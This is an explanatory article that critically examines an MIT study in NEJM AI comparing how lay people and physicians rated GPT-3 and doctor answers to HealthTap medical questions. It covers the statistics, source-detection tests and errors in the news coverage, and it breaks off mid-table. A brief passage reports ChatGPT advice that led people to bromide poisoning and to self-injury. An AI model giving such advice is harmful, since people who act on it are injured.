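# How lay people and physicians rated medical answers from doctors and AI without knowing the source: the MIT study in NEJM AI

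## What the study was and how it was reported

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025) is a study of how people without medical training judge short written answers to medical questions, some written by doctors and others generated by an AI. Its joint first authors, Shruthi Shekar and Pat Pataranutaporn, worked on it at the MIT Media Lab. Their coauthors were Pattie Maes, a professor at the lab; Chethan Sarabu, a physician at Stanford; and Guillermo Cecchi of IBM Research. The team had 300 lay participants and ten physicians rate the answers. According to the title, people "overtrust" medical advice from AI, meaning that they trust it more than its reliability warrants.

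*NEJM AI*, a journal for research on AI in medicine, received the manuscript in June 2023 and published it in May 2025. The team released a preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, in August 2024. Its supplement contains the exact question wordings, the participants' ages and detailed tables of results. News outlets covered the study again in January 2026. By then, the AI it used, a GPT-3 model from before ChatGPT, was several generations out of date.

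Shekar and colleagues asked whether lay people can tell a doctor's answer from an AI's, how they rate the two for validity, trustworthiness and completeness, and whether their ratings change when they know, or think they know, where an answer came from. Earlier studies had mostly asked experts. In a 2023 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, judges who were all experts rated ChatGPT's answers to questions on a public forum as better and more empathetic than physicians' answers. The MIT team worried that a patient may find a wrong answer persuasive and act on it, whereas a physician would probably discard it.

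### How the team set it up

The researchers took 150 medical questions with doctors' answers from HealthTap, an online health care provider, and used GPT-3 to generate another answer to each question. Four physicians sorted the AI answers into a high-accuracy and a low-accuracy group. For the lay experiments, the researchers selected 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. Each lay participant read ten questions, each with one answer picked at random from these 90. Participants scored the answers one at a time rather than choosing between a doctor's answer and an AI's answer shown side by side.

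| Part of the study | Who rated | What they knew about the source | What they were asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 100 lay participants recruited, 98 analysed | Nothing | Did a doctor or an AI write this? How confident are you? |
| Experiment 2 | 100 recruited, 96 analysed | Nothing | Is the answer valid, trustworthy, complete? Would you look for more information, follow the advice, seek medical attention? |
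| Experiment 3 | 100 recruited, 100 analysed | A randomly assigned source label, true or not | The same as in Experiment 2 |
| Physicians, told ratings | 4 physicians for the AI answers, 3 of them also for the doctors' answers | The true source | Is the answer accurate and complete? How definite is its advice? |
| Physicians, blind ratings | 6 other physicians | Nothing | The same as in the told ratings |

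In all three experiments lay participants also rated how well they understood the question and the answer.

A blind rating is one that a person gives without being told whether a doctor or an AI wrote the answer. Researchers use blinding because expectations can affect judgments. For example, someone who thinks little of AI may mark an answer down for its origin rather than its content. Comparing blind ratings with ratings by people who were given a source is one way to measure this effect. Blinded participants can still guess the source, though. In Experiment 2, participants read the instruction "Imagine you are asking your doctor this question" before the three questions about what they would do next, so even in the blind ratings they answered those questions while picturing the answer as a doctor's.

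### The people who did the rating

The lay participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. They had to be at least 18 and fluent in English, and the team aimed for equal numbers of men and women. The team excluded anyone who did not finish or who failed the screening questions and attention check, which removed two people from Experiment 1 and four from Experiment 2.

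The participants were mostly young. In Experiment 2, the source of the study's best-known results, 83 of the 96 were under 50 and only one was 65 or older. The other two experiments had similar age profiles, and only eight of the 294 participants across all three were 65 or older. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how older people, who use medical care most, would read such answers. Shekar and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that a sample recruited online may lean towards people who are comfortable with technology.

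The Experiment 2 group was more mixed in other respects. It included 48 men, 45 women, two non-binary people and one person who did not answer. Sixty-three participants were white, 14 were Asian or Pacific Islander, nine were Black and eight were Hispanic. Forty-five reported a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, though that count is a little rough because the team's table of education levels has no row for a master's degree. The participants were standing in for patients. None had asked the medical questions themselves, and they lacked the symptoms, history and worry that a real patient brings to an answer.

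The ten physicians were general physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco. The four who did the original sorting each received a $100 gift card. The group was small, and no more than four of them scored any single answer under the same conditions.

### The statistics

Most of the lay results are averages on a Likert scale. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "The given response is trustworthy" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For validity, they answered yes or no, which the team coded as 1 or 0, so a mean validity score of 0.81 indicates that 81% of ratings were yes.

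In Experiment 2, participants rated how well they understood the medical question. This item is a useful example of how the numbers work because the ratings should not depend on who answered the question. The mean, which is the sum of the ratings divided by their number, was 3.98 for questions shown with doctors' answers, 4.07 with high-accuracy AI answers and 3.87 with low-accuracy AI answers. The standard deviation measures how far individual ratings typically lie from the mean, and is the square root of the average squared distance from it. For the questions with doctors' answers it was 1.35, which is large for a scale from 1 to 5. Because 3.98 plus 1.35 is more than 5, the ratings cannot be spread evenly around the mean. Most must have been 4s and 5s, with a minority much lower.

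The p-value is the probability of getting differences at least as large as the observed ones if the kind of answer made no difference. For the three means it was 0.43, so chance alone would produce gaps this large 43% of the time, and they are not good evidence of a real difference. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. Even a small difference can be significant. A large p-value means only that the data did not show a difference, which is weaker than showing that two things are equal. This matters here because the finding that lay participants rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers rests on differences that were not significant.

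Comparing three kinds of answer in pairs takes three tests, and three independent tests at the 0.05 level would produce at least one false positive about 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). The team corrected for this with a sequential Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three, multiplies the next by two, and leaves the largest alone, except that no corrected value may be lower than the one before it. That last rule is why two comparisons for trustworthiness in the supplement have the same p-value, 0.1556. The correction the team describes applies only to the pairs within one survey question, so it does not account for the number of questions. In Experiment 3, people answered eight questions about each of three kinds of answer, which makes 24 tests. Even if source labels had no effect, about one of those tests would be expected to give a p-value below 0.05.

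The remaining complication is that each person rated ten answers. The 96 people in Experiment 2 produced roughly 960 ratings, but these are not 960 independent pieces of evidence. Somebody who gives a 5 to everything contributes ten 5s, and all ten reflect one habit. The same goes for the answers. Some eight to twelve people rated each one, so a single confusing answer drags down a whole cluster of scores. The team therefore used a mixed-effects model, which splits each rating into parts:

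rating = average for that kind of answer + this person's leaning + this answer's own quality + leftover noise

The first part is a "fixed" effect, which is what the study was designed to estimate. The next two are "random" effects, which the model treats as draws from wider populations of people and answers. For trustworthiness in Experiment 2, these two accounted for about 40% of the variation in ratings, so ignoring them would misstate how certain the results are. The term for individual answers is especially important because the study compares kinds of answer and has only 30 of each, a limitation that more participants would not have fixed.

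### The news coverage

A New York Post article seems to have prompted much of the attention in January 2026. A blogger summarised the article in *The AI Will See You Now* (2026), posted on January 27. According to the blogger, 300 people evaluated medical advice from a doctor or an AI, and "across the board" they rated the AI's answers as more accurate, valid, trustworthy and complete, including advice that could lead to unnecessary or harmful medical actions.

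Much of that needs correcting. Only the physicians rated accuracy. "Across the board" is also too strong, because in the blind ratings only the high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers on validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The figure of 300 is right for the lay experiments combined, but only the 96 people in Experiment 2 rated trust without knowing the source. The 98 in Experiment 1 guessed the source and were not asked about trust, and the 100 in Experiment 3 all read a source label first. DHInsights, a digital health news site, had made the same mistake in November 2025, when it reported that all 300 had rated trust blind.

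All 300 participants were lay people, and the ten physicians were additional. The study's summary on MIT Media Lab's project page makes this easy to miss. The team gives the total of 300 participants, reports the findings of the separate experiments together, and a few lines later mentions the bias of "both experts and nonexperts", so a hurried reader could conclude that the 300 included doctors.

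The remark about harmful actions also comes from the team, who describe the advice in the low-accuracy AI answers as potentially harmful. Some of it may well have been, but nobody in the study rated harm. The physicians rated accuracy, completeness and how definite the advice was, and an answer could land in the low-accuracy group because most of them marked it "Maybe", meaning its content was debatable or depended on the situation. The team did soften one claim after the preprint, cutting "if not more" from the abstract's statement that the low-accuracy AI answers performed very similarly to doctors' answers.

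The study appeared in *NEJM AI*, which shares a publisher with the far better known *New England Journal of Medicine* but is a separate journal. The two were already being confused by August 2025, the date of a tech-news article that Jikguard reposted in *Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors*. That article named the wrong journal and gave the publication month as June instead of May, but it correctly identified the AI as an older GPT-3 model.

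Hedrih (2025) gave a better account in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, on the psychology news site PsyPost, naming the right journal and model and describing the three experiments separately. Hedrih also raised a fair objection to the comparison, which is that doctors on a public forum tend to answer as volunteers and probably aim to be useful rather than as thorough as possible. But Hedrih wrongly wrote that participants rated high-accuracy AI answers significantly above both doctors' answers and low-accuracy AI answers. Only the difference from doctors' answers was significant. Between high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers, the p-values were 0.12 for validity, 0.16 for trustworthiness and 0.18 for completeness. If anything, the correction makes the finding more worrying, because the experiment did not show that lay participants could tell the AI's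 better answers from its worse ones.

The study tested an older model, but the January items also set it beside stories of people who were harmed after following ChatGPT's advice, so readers could naturally assume that ChatGPT was the AI tested. VICE tells these stories more fully. A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut down on salt replaced it with sodium bromide for three months, at ChatGPT's suggestion, and was hospitalized with bromide poisoning. A Moroccan man asked about a growth near his anus, and ChatGPT mentioned hemorrhoids and suggested elastic ligation, in which a rubber band cuts off the blood supply. He tried it on himself with a thread. The growth was a three-centimetre genital wart. Both men consulted a chatbot about their own bodies and acted on its answers, whereas participants in the MIT study read single short answers to other people's questions and then filled in a form.

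## The questions, the answers and how physicians sorted them

The 90 answers that lay participants rated came from a larger pool built on 150 questions from HealthTap's public forum. Shekar and colleagues chose 25 questions from each of six domains: prevention and risk factors, conditions and symptoms, diagnostics and tests, procedures and surgeries, medications and treatments, and recovery and wellness. They took one doctor's answer to each question. In one question, an offensive lineman asks how to tape his hands. In others, the parent of a three-month-old asks when a cough becomes worrying, and someone asks whether medical marijuana is safe with two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker.

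### What a HealthTap answer is

The public forum is free, and volunteer doctors answer the questions. One of them told a user on HealthTap (2018) that any of thousands of doctors might pick up a question, and that they might skip repetitive or confusing ones. HealthTap says in *Meet our expert online doctors* that an editorial board checks each doctor's training and licence and reviews the written advice, though this review does not seem to cover spelling.

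The answers are short by design. In InformationWeek's *Ask A Doctor*, an article from about six months after HealthTap's test launch, its chief executive, Ron Gutman, said that doctors had 400 characters per reply, so a patient who wanted to know more would have to visit a physician. He also insisted that the doctors were providing education, not advice, partly to limit their legal risk. The limit was still there in 2015. When a user of HealthTap (2014) complained of being unable to explain a condition in 150 characters, a critical care doctor replied that it would be hard to answer in 400. The MIT team therefore asked lay participants whether an answer was "complete and satisfactory", and whether they would follow its advice, even though HealthTap's answers were meant to be neither complete nor advice. Hedrih was right to suspect that the doctors were not doing their most thorough work,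 which the format would not have allowed.

Each reply also starts with a few words and a colon, apparently from a separate field that holds about 20 characters. One doctor's "Subcutaneous emphysema" on HealthTap (2017) is cut off at exactly 20 characters, as "Subcutaneous emphyse:". Some doctors used the field as a headline, and some started their sentence in it. Others evidently had no use for it. In a thread about collapsed lungs on HealthTap (2014), several replies open with "Ignore:", which presumably refers to the heading. The field is also why the doctor's answer about the baby's cough opens with "Basics:". Regular users of the site may have learned to skip these openings, but someone new to it would see an answer that starts oddly.

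The original posts behind the study's examples show how HealthTap's format shaped the answers. The pacemaker answer (HealthTap, 2016) has exactly 400 characters after the colon, which would explain why its author left out so many verbs and articles. The team made the taping answer, about 137 words long, by joining two posts by one hand surgeon (HealthTap, 2013). The first post has 399 characters, and the second continues where it stopped. Three doctors replied to the question about the baby's cough (HealthTap, 2019), and the team used one of their replies. The preprint gives no rule for choosing among several replies.

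However, all five doctors' answers printed in the preprint are longer than the average of 46.9 words. An answer of average length would easily fit within the 400-character limit, which severely constrained some doctors but probably didn't affect many others.

Doctors on the forum had an advantage because they could know something about the person asking. A reply on HealthTap (2018) about headaches after a brain injury mentions a 17-year-old female, although the question printed in the study gives neither age nor sex. The doctor, who is listed under anti-aging medicine, repeated the question, which took up more than 40% of the reply, and then recommended seeing a primary care doctor or a pediatric neurologist. If GPT-3 received the questions as printed, it had to answer without such details about the patient.

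### How GPT-3 produced its answers

The model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions and released in 2022. Shekar and colleagues kept the default settings, including a temperature of 0.7 and a maximum length of 256 tokens, because they wanted to see how the basic model performed.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score z for every token that could come next, and the temperature T controls how the scores become probabilities:

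p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. At T = 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens, and close to zero the software almost always picks the likeliest one. If two candidates have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, then at 0.7 they have about 88% and 12%. GPT-3 therefore usually produced the likelier tokens, but a second run on the same question could have given a different answer, perhaps a better or worse one. The team used one answer per question. That is fine for studying how people react to a given text, but it means the share of accurate answers depends slightly on chance.

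The maximum length of 256 tokens is roughly 190 English words, or about 1,000 characters. This gave GPT-3 two and a half times as much room as a doctor had in a single HealthTap post. Its answers rarely used that room, averaging little more than 40 words.

### Two of the pairs

One question, which HealthTap lists as coming from a 25-year-old, reads "Will getting lung reduction surgery fix my subcutaneous emphysema?" *Postoperative subcutaneous emphysema* (Lodhia and Tenconi, 2021) defines the condition as air trapped in the tissue under the skin. According to HealthLink BC, a Canadian health information service, surgeons perform lung volume reduction only for severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or certain types of emphysema, removing a large area of damaged lung so that the rest can expand. That emphysema is a disease of the lung itself. The person asking may well have confused the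 two conditions, which share a name.

The doctor's 66-word answer begins with "No" and explains that the trapped air usually comes from a collapsed lung, that the treatment is a drainage tube between the ribs, and that lung reduction is an elective operation, not a remedy for an acute problem. GPT-3's answer is one 16-word sentence saying that the surgery "may improve subcutaneous emphysema, but this is not guaranteed".

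The AI answer's caution is misplaced, because warning that success is not certain implies that the operation is a reasonable thing to try. A lay reader would still think the answer sounds careful and find nothing in it to object to. Lodhia and Tenconi point out that chest surgery inherently injures lung tissue and that subcutaneous emphysema is not uncommon afterwards, so an operation on the lung could even cause the condition it was supposed to fix. The doctor's answer is clearly better here, and anyone who preferred the AI's would have been misled.

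One person asked about interactions between marijuana and lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide and a pacemaker that "performs 87%" of an elderly person's heartbeats. The doctor opened with "2 difficulties with: this question" and spent most of the 400 characters objecting to the word "perform", since a pacemaker only emits small electrical shocks when it detects no contraction in time. The doctor addressed the interactions only in the last sentence, writing that no trial data exist, "though zero basis to believe healthy". GPT-3's answer also described the research as limited, then recommended talking to a healthcare provider first, especially for someone on other medications, and repeated that advice in slightly different words.

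Neither answer contains much information. The AI's answer is padded, but it addresses the question and suggests something sensible to do. The doctor's is more knowledgeable about pacemakers but nearly useless to someone deciding whether to take the drug. A lay participant who scored the AI's answer higher here would not be overtrusting it. The study's averages combine cases like this one with cases like the lung question, and a high trust rating counts the same in both.

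### Length, sentiment and readability

Shekar and colleagues used three automatic measures to check whether the three kinds of answer differed in language, since differences in style could explain differences in ratings.

| Measure | Doctors' answers: mean (SD) | High-accuracy AI: mean (SD) | Low-accuracy AI: mean (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 46.9 (20.3) | 43.6 (30.1) | 40.0 (26.4) | 0.154 |
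| Sentiment (VADER) | 0.03 (0.63) | −0.13 (0.59) | 0.05 (0.56) | 0.107 |
| Readability (Flesch Reading Ease) | 24.6 (26.8) | 20.8 (36.7) | 30.4 (33.2) | 0.250 |

VADER is a program built for social media posts. It looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms, applies some rules for things like negation, and returns a score from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). All three averages are close to neutral. Flesch Reading Ease is a formula from the 1940s in which a higher score means easier text:

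score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

GPT-3's sentence about lung surgery has 16 words and 32 syllables, so its score is 206.835 − 16.24 − 169.2, or about 21. By convention, a score below 30 means a text is very difficult and suitable for university graduates. But anyone who knows what subcutaneous emphysema is can easily follow the sentence, and the person who asked the question had used the term. Long medical words lower the score, and they often come from the question.

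None of the differences was significant, and the preprint treats this as having controlled for language as a confounder, that is, as a rival explanation for the ratings. That goes too far. A large p-value cannot show that the texts were alike and, more seriously, the three measures leave out important aspects of language. The lung sentence would keep its Flesch score of 21 if its 16 words were put in random order, and misspellings would barely change the score, because a misspelled word has about as many syllables as the correct one. VADER was not designed to detect whether a text sounds professional, and a word count measures only length.

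The doctors' answers have features that these measures miss. In the taping answer, the surgeon wrote "iif" for "if", "gt" for "get" and "circulaiton" for "circulation", and ended by saying that tape is no substitute for a swollen injured digit, which can't be quite what he meant. The lung answer shortens "subcutaneous" to "Subcut." and the cough answer has "it's" for "its". The openings before the colon are another such feature. GPT-3's answers are in complete, correctly spelled sentences. Any reader would quickly notice the difference, and most people, fairly or not, take careless writing as a sign of careless thinking.

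The lay participants' ratings support the same conclusion. In Experiment 2, they agreed less strongly that they understood the doctors' answers (mean 3.97 out of 5) than the high-accuracy AI answers (4.58) or the low-accuracy ones (4.48; p < 0.0001 for both differences). So something that the three measures did not capture made the doctors' answers harder to follow. It could have been content rather than style, for instance if doctors tried to explain more in the same number of words. Still, it is hard to maintain that language was controlled when readers reported such a clear difference in understanding.

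The team could have tested the effect of style fairly easily by correcting the doctors' spelling, removing the openings and showing the edited answers to another group. If the gap in trust had shrunk, style would have been part of the cause. Without such a test, the higher ratings for AI answers may reflect what they contained, how they were written, or both. This hardly matters to a patient reading a chatbot's reply, which comes in clean prose anyway and may well benefit from it, but it matters a good deal for the claim that lay people prefer AI's medical content to that of doctors, since some of them may simply have preferred the text without typos.

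### How four physicians scored the AI answers

The four physicians received the questions and GPT-3's answers in a spreadsheet. They marked each question as easy, medium or difficult, and scored each answer on three scales. The accuracy scale asked whether all the information in the answer was accurate, and had three options:

- Yes: everything is accurate and up to date.
- Maybe: the information is open to debate or depends heavily on the situation.
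- No: the answer includes inaccurate information.

Strength measured how definite the advice was, on a scale from 1 (a single firm recommendation) through 0 (a choice of options) to −1 (a very passive answer). The physicians again chose yes, maybe or no for completeness. The team added this rating so that physicians could mark an answer as accurate but incomplete, instead of lowering its accuracy score, if it gave one correct treatment but left out others, for example. The team sorted the answers by accuracy alone. The physicians knew that an AI had written every answer, which may have made them stricter.

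The team added up the four accuracy ratings for each answer, counting yes as 3, maybe as 2 and no as 1. They put answers with a compiled score of 10 to 12 in the high-accuracy group and those with 4 to 9 in the low-accuracy group.

| Compiled score | Possible ratings by the four physicians | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 yes | High |
| 11 | 3 yes, 1 maybe | High |
| 10 | 2 yes, 2 maybe; or 3 yes, 1 no | High |
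| 9 | 1 yes, 3 maybe; or 2 yes, 1 maybe, 1 no | Low |
| 8 | 4 maybe; or 1 yes, 2 maybe, 1 no; or 2 yes, 2 no | Low |
| 7 | 3 maybe, 1 no; or 1 yes, 1 maybe, 2 no | Low |
| 6 | 2 maybe, 2 no; or 1 yes, 3 no | Low |
| 5 | 1 maybe, 3 no | Low |
| 4 | 4 no | Low |

The preprint also states the rule in words, which do not quite match the numerical cutoff. In the main text, a high-accuracy answer has at most two maybes and no "no" ratings. An answer with three yeses and one no breaks that rule, yet it totals 10 and so counts as high accuracy. The supplement requires only two maybes or fewer, which, read literally, would admit an answer that all four physicians had marked as inaccurate. The team cannot have intended this and surely applied the numerical cutoff. An answer with three yeses and one no still matters, because one physician in four found something false in it, and that physician may be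 the one who knows the subject. The preprint does not report how many answers had this pattern.

The description of the low-accuracy group is also imprecise. Most of each member's ratings are supposed to be "maybe" or worse, but two yeses, a maybe and a no total 9, which counts as low accuracy even though only half of the ratings are below "yes".

### What "low accuracy" covers

By this rule, 84 of GPT-3's 150 answers (56.0%) were of high accuracy and 66 (44.0%) were of low accuracy. The low-accuracy group ranges from answers that scored 9, just below the cutoff, down to any that all four physicians marked as inaccurate. The preprint does not report how many answers had each score.

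An answer in this group was therefore not necessarily wrong, though news coverage gave that impression. DHInsights, for example, described the low-accuracy answers as containing errors or inappropriate recommendations, which may well be true of some. But an answer could score 9 with one "yes" and three "maybes", meaning that one physician found it entirely accurate and three thought it debatable or dependent on the patient's circumstances. Even an answer with four "maybes", which scores 8, had no physician calling anything in it false. A total of 9 can also include a "no", and we can't tell how many of the 66 answers had one without the individual ratings.

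A "maybe" can also reflect the question more than the answer. People on the forum asked about their own bodies in a sentence or two, without a medical history or an examination, so much honest advice depends heavily on the situation. For example, if someone with a pacemaker asked whether to use cannabis, a physician who marked a sensible answer as "maybe" would be following the instructions correctly.

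The lung answer is hard to score for a different reason. It suggests that an operation may help, but the operation is for another disease. One physician could call that false and another could call it debatable, since "may" is not a definite claim. GPT-3 hedged a lot, and a three-point accuracy scale does not handle hedged statements well. The preprint gives no scores for its example answers, so we don't know how the four physicians judged this one.

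The preprint also does not report how many of the 30 low-accuracy answers in the lay experiments received a "no" from at least one physician. Lay participants trusted these answers about as much as doctors' answers, but they may have been trusting false statements, arguable ones or a mixture. Trust in arguable advice would be a weaker finding than trust in false medical information. To measure trust in false information, the researchers would have needed a group of only those answers that physicians agreed were wrong.

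Shekar and colleagues list the use of only four physicians as a limitation but do not think it critical, because the scores were reduced to two categories. Small disagreements do not affect the category of an answer with a very high or very low score. Near the cutoff, however, one physician who changes a maybe to a yes raises an answer's score from 9 to 10 and moves it into the other group.

Chance alone could have produced a split close to the one the team found. If all 150 answers were equally good, and each physician independently answered yes 45% of the time, maybe 50% and no 5%, an answer could score 10 or more by getting four yeses (4.1% of the time), three yeses and a maybe (18.2%), two yeses and two maybes (30.4%) or three yeses and a no (1.8%). In total, 54.5% of answers would be rated high accuracy, close to the real 56.0%. The real answers surely did differ in quality, and the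 physicians will have agreed on many of them. But the preprint contains no measure of how far the four agreed, such as the correlation between their scores, so the gap in quality between the groups could be large or modest. If it was modest, it would be understandable that lay participants didn't see it.

The two groups of AI answers also cover different questions, because GPT-3 wrote only one answer per question and each answer was classed as either high or low accuracy. GPT-3 presumably did better on easier questions, which would mean that the questions in the low-accuracy group were harder or vaguer. The physicians' ratings of question difficulty could have tested this, but the preprint doesn't report them.

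The team did not sort the doctors' answers this way. Three of the four physicians scored them later, but the team kept them as a single group regardless of quality. The high-accuracy AI answers were those left after the physicians had removed the weaker 44%, so their advantage over the doctors' answers in the lay ratings is that of a selected group over an unselected one. The 30 doctors' answers from HealthTap shown to lay participants could have included some with factual mistakes, whereas physicians had already screened the 30 high-accuracy GPT-3 answers for such mistakes.

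## Whether lay participants could tell doctors' answers from AI answers

The doctors and GPT-3 wrote so differently that a careful reader might have learned to tell their answers apart. In Experiment 1, 98 lay participants each labeled ten answers as written by a "doctor" or an "AI text generator" and rated their confidence in each choice on a 1-to-5 agreement scale. The form had no "don't know" option, so participants with no idea had to guess.

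| Kind of answer | Guessed correctly | Said "AI" | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers | 50% | 50% | 3.94 | 3.98 |
| High-accuracy AI answers | 53% | 53% | 3.78 | 3.77 |
| Low-accuracy AI answers | 50% | 50% | 3.94 | 4.02 |

Participants guessed "AI" about half the time, whichever kind of answer they were reading. They were fairly sure of their guesses, with average confidence close to 3.9 out of 5. This rating measures agreement with a statement, so it doesn't mean they expected to be right 78% of the time. Their confidence was practically the same for right and wrong guesses (p = 0.68, 0.93 and 0.95 for the three kinds of answer). The preprint's text gives 3.94 in two places where its statistical table gives 3.98 and 3.78, apparently a copying error.

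### The guessing baseline and d′

Participants correctly identified the source of an answer about 51% of the time. GPT-3 wrote 60 of the 90 answers in the pool, so someone who always chose "AI" without reading the answers would have scored about 67%, and someone who always chose "doctor" about 33%. The score expected from chance therefore depends on how people guess. Comparing participants with the 67% figure is a little unfair, because the preprint does not mention telling them the proportions, and people offered two options tend to assume that both come up equally often.

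The percentage of correct guesses therefore mixes the ability to notice a difference with a habit of favouring one reply. Psychologists separate the two with the sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of AI answers called "AI") − z(share of doctors' answers called "AI")

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The formula assumes that each answer seems more or less machine-like to the reader, who says "AI" once this impression passes a personal threshold. The impressions from AI answers form one bell curve, those from doctors' answers form another, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks. A suspicious reader with a low threshold might say "AI" for 90% of the AI answers and for about 90% of the doctors' answers too. The two z values then cancel, and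 d′ is about 0.

d′ is z(0.53) − z(0.50), or about 0.08, for the high-accuracy AI answers and 0 for the low-accuracy ones. When both sources are equally common, a reader with no bias towards replying "doctor" or "AI" would be right 69% of the time with a d′ of 1, but less than 52% of the time with a d′ of 0.08.

The experiment rules out a strong ability to tell the sources apart, but not a slight one. The 98 participants made about 980 guesses, or roughly 330 for each kind of answer. If every guess were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the d′ of 0.08 would run from about −0.12 to 0.27, and a d′ of 0.27 corresponds to being right about 55% of the time. The real interval is probably somewhat wider because each person guessed ten times.

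Participants called doctors' and AI answers "AI" at almost the same rate, which is the evidence that they could not distinguish the sources. Shekar and colleagues instead cite a p-value of 0.65, but it comes from a test of whether the share of correct guesses differed between the three kinds of answer. Participants who were right 90% of the time about all three could have produced the same p-value. If everybody had always said "AI", the test would have shown an enormous difference in the share of correct guesses between doctors' and AI answers, even though nobody had distinguished them.

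In the team's statistical model, differences between participants and between answers accounted for about 17% of the variation in whether a guess was right. Some answers may have been easy to identify while most readers misjudged others, or a few participants may have been good at the task and a few consistently wrong. The preprint does not separate these possibilities or give the share of correct guesses for each answer.

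### Why the clues did not help

Participants noticed some difference between the texts but couldn't use it to guess the source correctly. As in Experiment 2, they agreed more strongly that they understood the AI answers (means of 4.53 for high-accuracy and 4.56 for low-accuracy answers) than the doctors' answers (4.32), and both differences were significant.

One plausible reason is that the same clue could suggest either source. A misspelling might suggest a doctor typing in a hurry or, to someone who thinks little of AI, a faulty program. Clean prose could come from an educated professional or a machine. The team did not ask participants for their reasons, so this is a guess, but there is evidence from elsewhere that people rely on poor clues. According to *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026), *Human heuristics for AI-generated language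 are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) found that people failed to recognise AI-written self-presentations partly because they relied on misleading features such as grammar and topic.

Shulman and colleagues then looked for the same problem in health advice. They showed 252 British adults three questions about either diabetes or back pain, each with a reply from a physician on Reddit or from GPT-3.5, and asked them to identify the source of each reply and give their reasons. The researchers had told the model to answer as a doctor, limited the length of its replies and cut its disclaimers. Participants who read about diabetes got an average of 1.42 out of three right, when guessing would give 1.5. Those who read about back pain averaged 2.02.

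The participants' comments help to explain the gap. Twenty-nine comments mentioned the emotional tone of the AI's diabetes advice, while only one mentioned the tone of its back pain advice. Participants took warmth as a sign of a human author, and they more often found the back pain replies generic, formal and repetitive. One participant, asked how to make one reply more human, wrote "Lose the vagueness, waffle and arse-covering". There were only three questions per condition, so the difference may have more to do with those particular replies than with the conditions themselves.

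People who had the condition, or lived with someone who did, did not score detectably better than others. Practising first on examples, with feedback and notes pointing out things like redundant wording, also made no detectable difference for the 127 participants who did so. In contrast, *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, a 2025 study, found that both medical and humanities experts could identify ChatGPT's essays, largely by style and regardless of how well they knew the content.

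### What this means for the blind ratings

Experiment 1 matters most for interpreting Experiment 2, in which other participants rated the same pool of answers for trust. If those raters had recognised the AI answers, their ratings could have reflected their opinion of AI. Experiment 1 is good evidence that they mostly didn't recognise them, since people from the same website failed to do so even when asked to.

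The participants in Experiment 2 had less reason to look for one. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 detection studies, includes an experiment by Kober and colleagues in which people chatted with either a human or a chatbot. Accuracy was 85% among those who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot and 52% among those who did not. The experiment had only 21 participants, all women, so the exact figures are unreliable, but it makes sense that people detect less when they aren't looking.

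Some participants in Experiment 2 may still have guessed, perhaps confidently, who wrote an answer. Their guesses should not have favoured either source much. If people suspect AI equally often when reading doctors' answers and GPT-3's, that suspicion should raise or lower the ratings of both by about the same amount.

Even when blinding succeeds, an answer's style still affects how people rate it, and people who cannot identify the source may find the texts different. Shekar and colleagues conclude that participants perceived the answers as "remarkably similar", but participants' ratings of how well they understood the answers contradict this.

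Blinding can fail badly when the texts differ more. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three physicians compare ChatGPT-3.5's answers to 70 drug queries with answers from a hospital's drug information service. They removed phrases in which the chatbot identified itself but did not limit the length of its answers, which had a median of 186 words, compared with 77 for the hospital's. The three evaluators, all coauthors of the study, identified 98.6% to 100% of the chatbot's answers. Krichevsky and colleagues acknowledge that this amounted to unblinding. The evaluators preferred the hospital's answers, but it is hard to know how much knowing the source contributed to that preference.

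### Other tests with medical text

Lay people in another study did better than the MIT participants. For *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) took ten real patient messages in January 2023 and showed 392 American adults either the provider's reply or ChatGPT's. The participants correctly identified 65.5% of ChatGPT's replies and 65.1% of the provider's.

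Several features of that test made the sources easier to tell apart. Participants knew that five replies came from each source, and they could more than double their $2 payment by guessing well. All the human replies came from a single provider, whose style they could get used to, whereas many different doctors write on HealthTap. Participants also had more text to judge, since the two replies printed in the paper are roughly 130 and 150 words long, about three times the MIT average. On the other hand, Nov and colleagues had removed the most obvious clues by matching the lengths, correcting the provider's typos and deleting the chatbot's advice to consult a provider. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 85.7% depending on the question, which suggests that an overall figure depends heavily on which texts a team picks.

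Health professionals have had mixed results in telling AI text from text written by people. Kaur and colleagues, whose study appears in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (2025), gave 49 health professionals messages from GPT-3.5 and from doctors. In *A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare* (2023), two physicians judged clinical notes, half of them written by a model called GatorTronGPT. *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (2025) had physicians identify the source of answers to radiation oncology questions. Each study reports enough data to calculate d′ as for Experiment 1.

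| Study | Who judged | AI text called "AI" | Human text called "AI" | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues, high-accuracy AI answers | 98 lay people | 53% | 50% | 0.08 |
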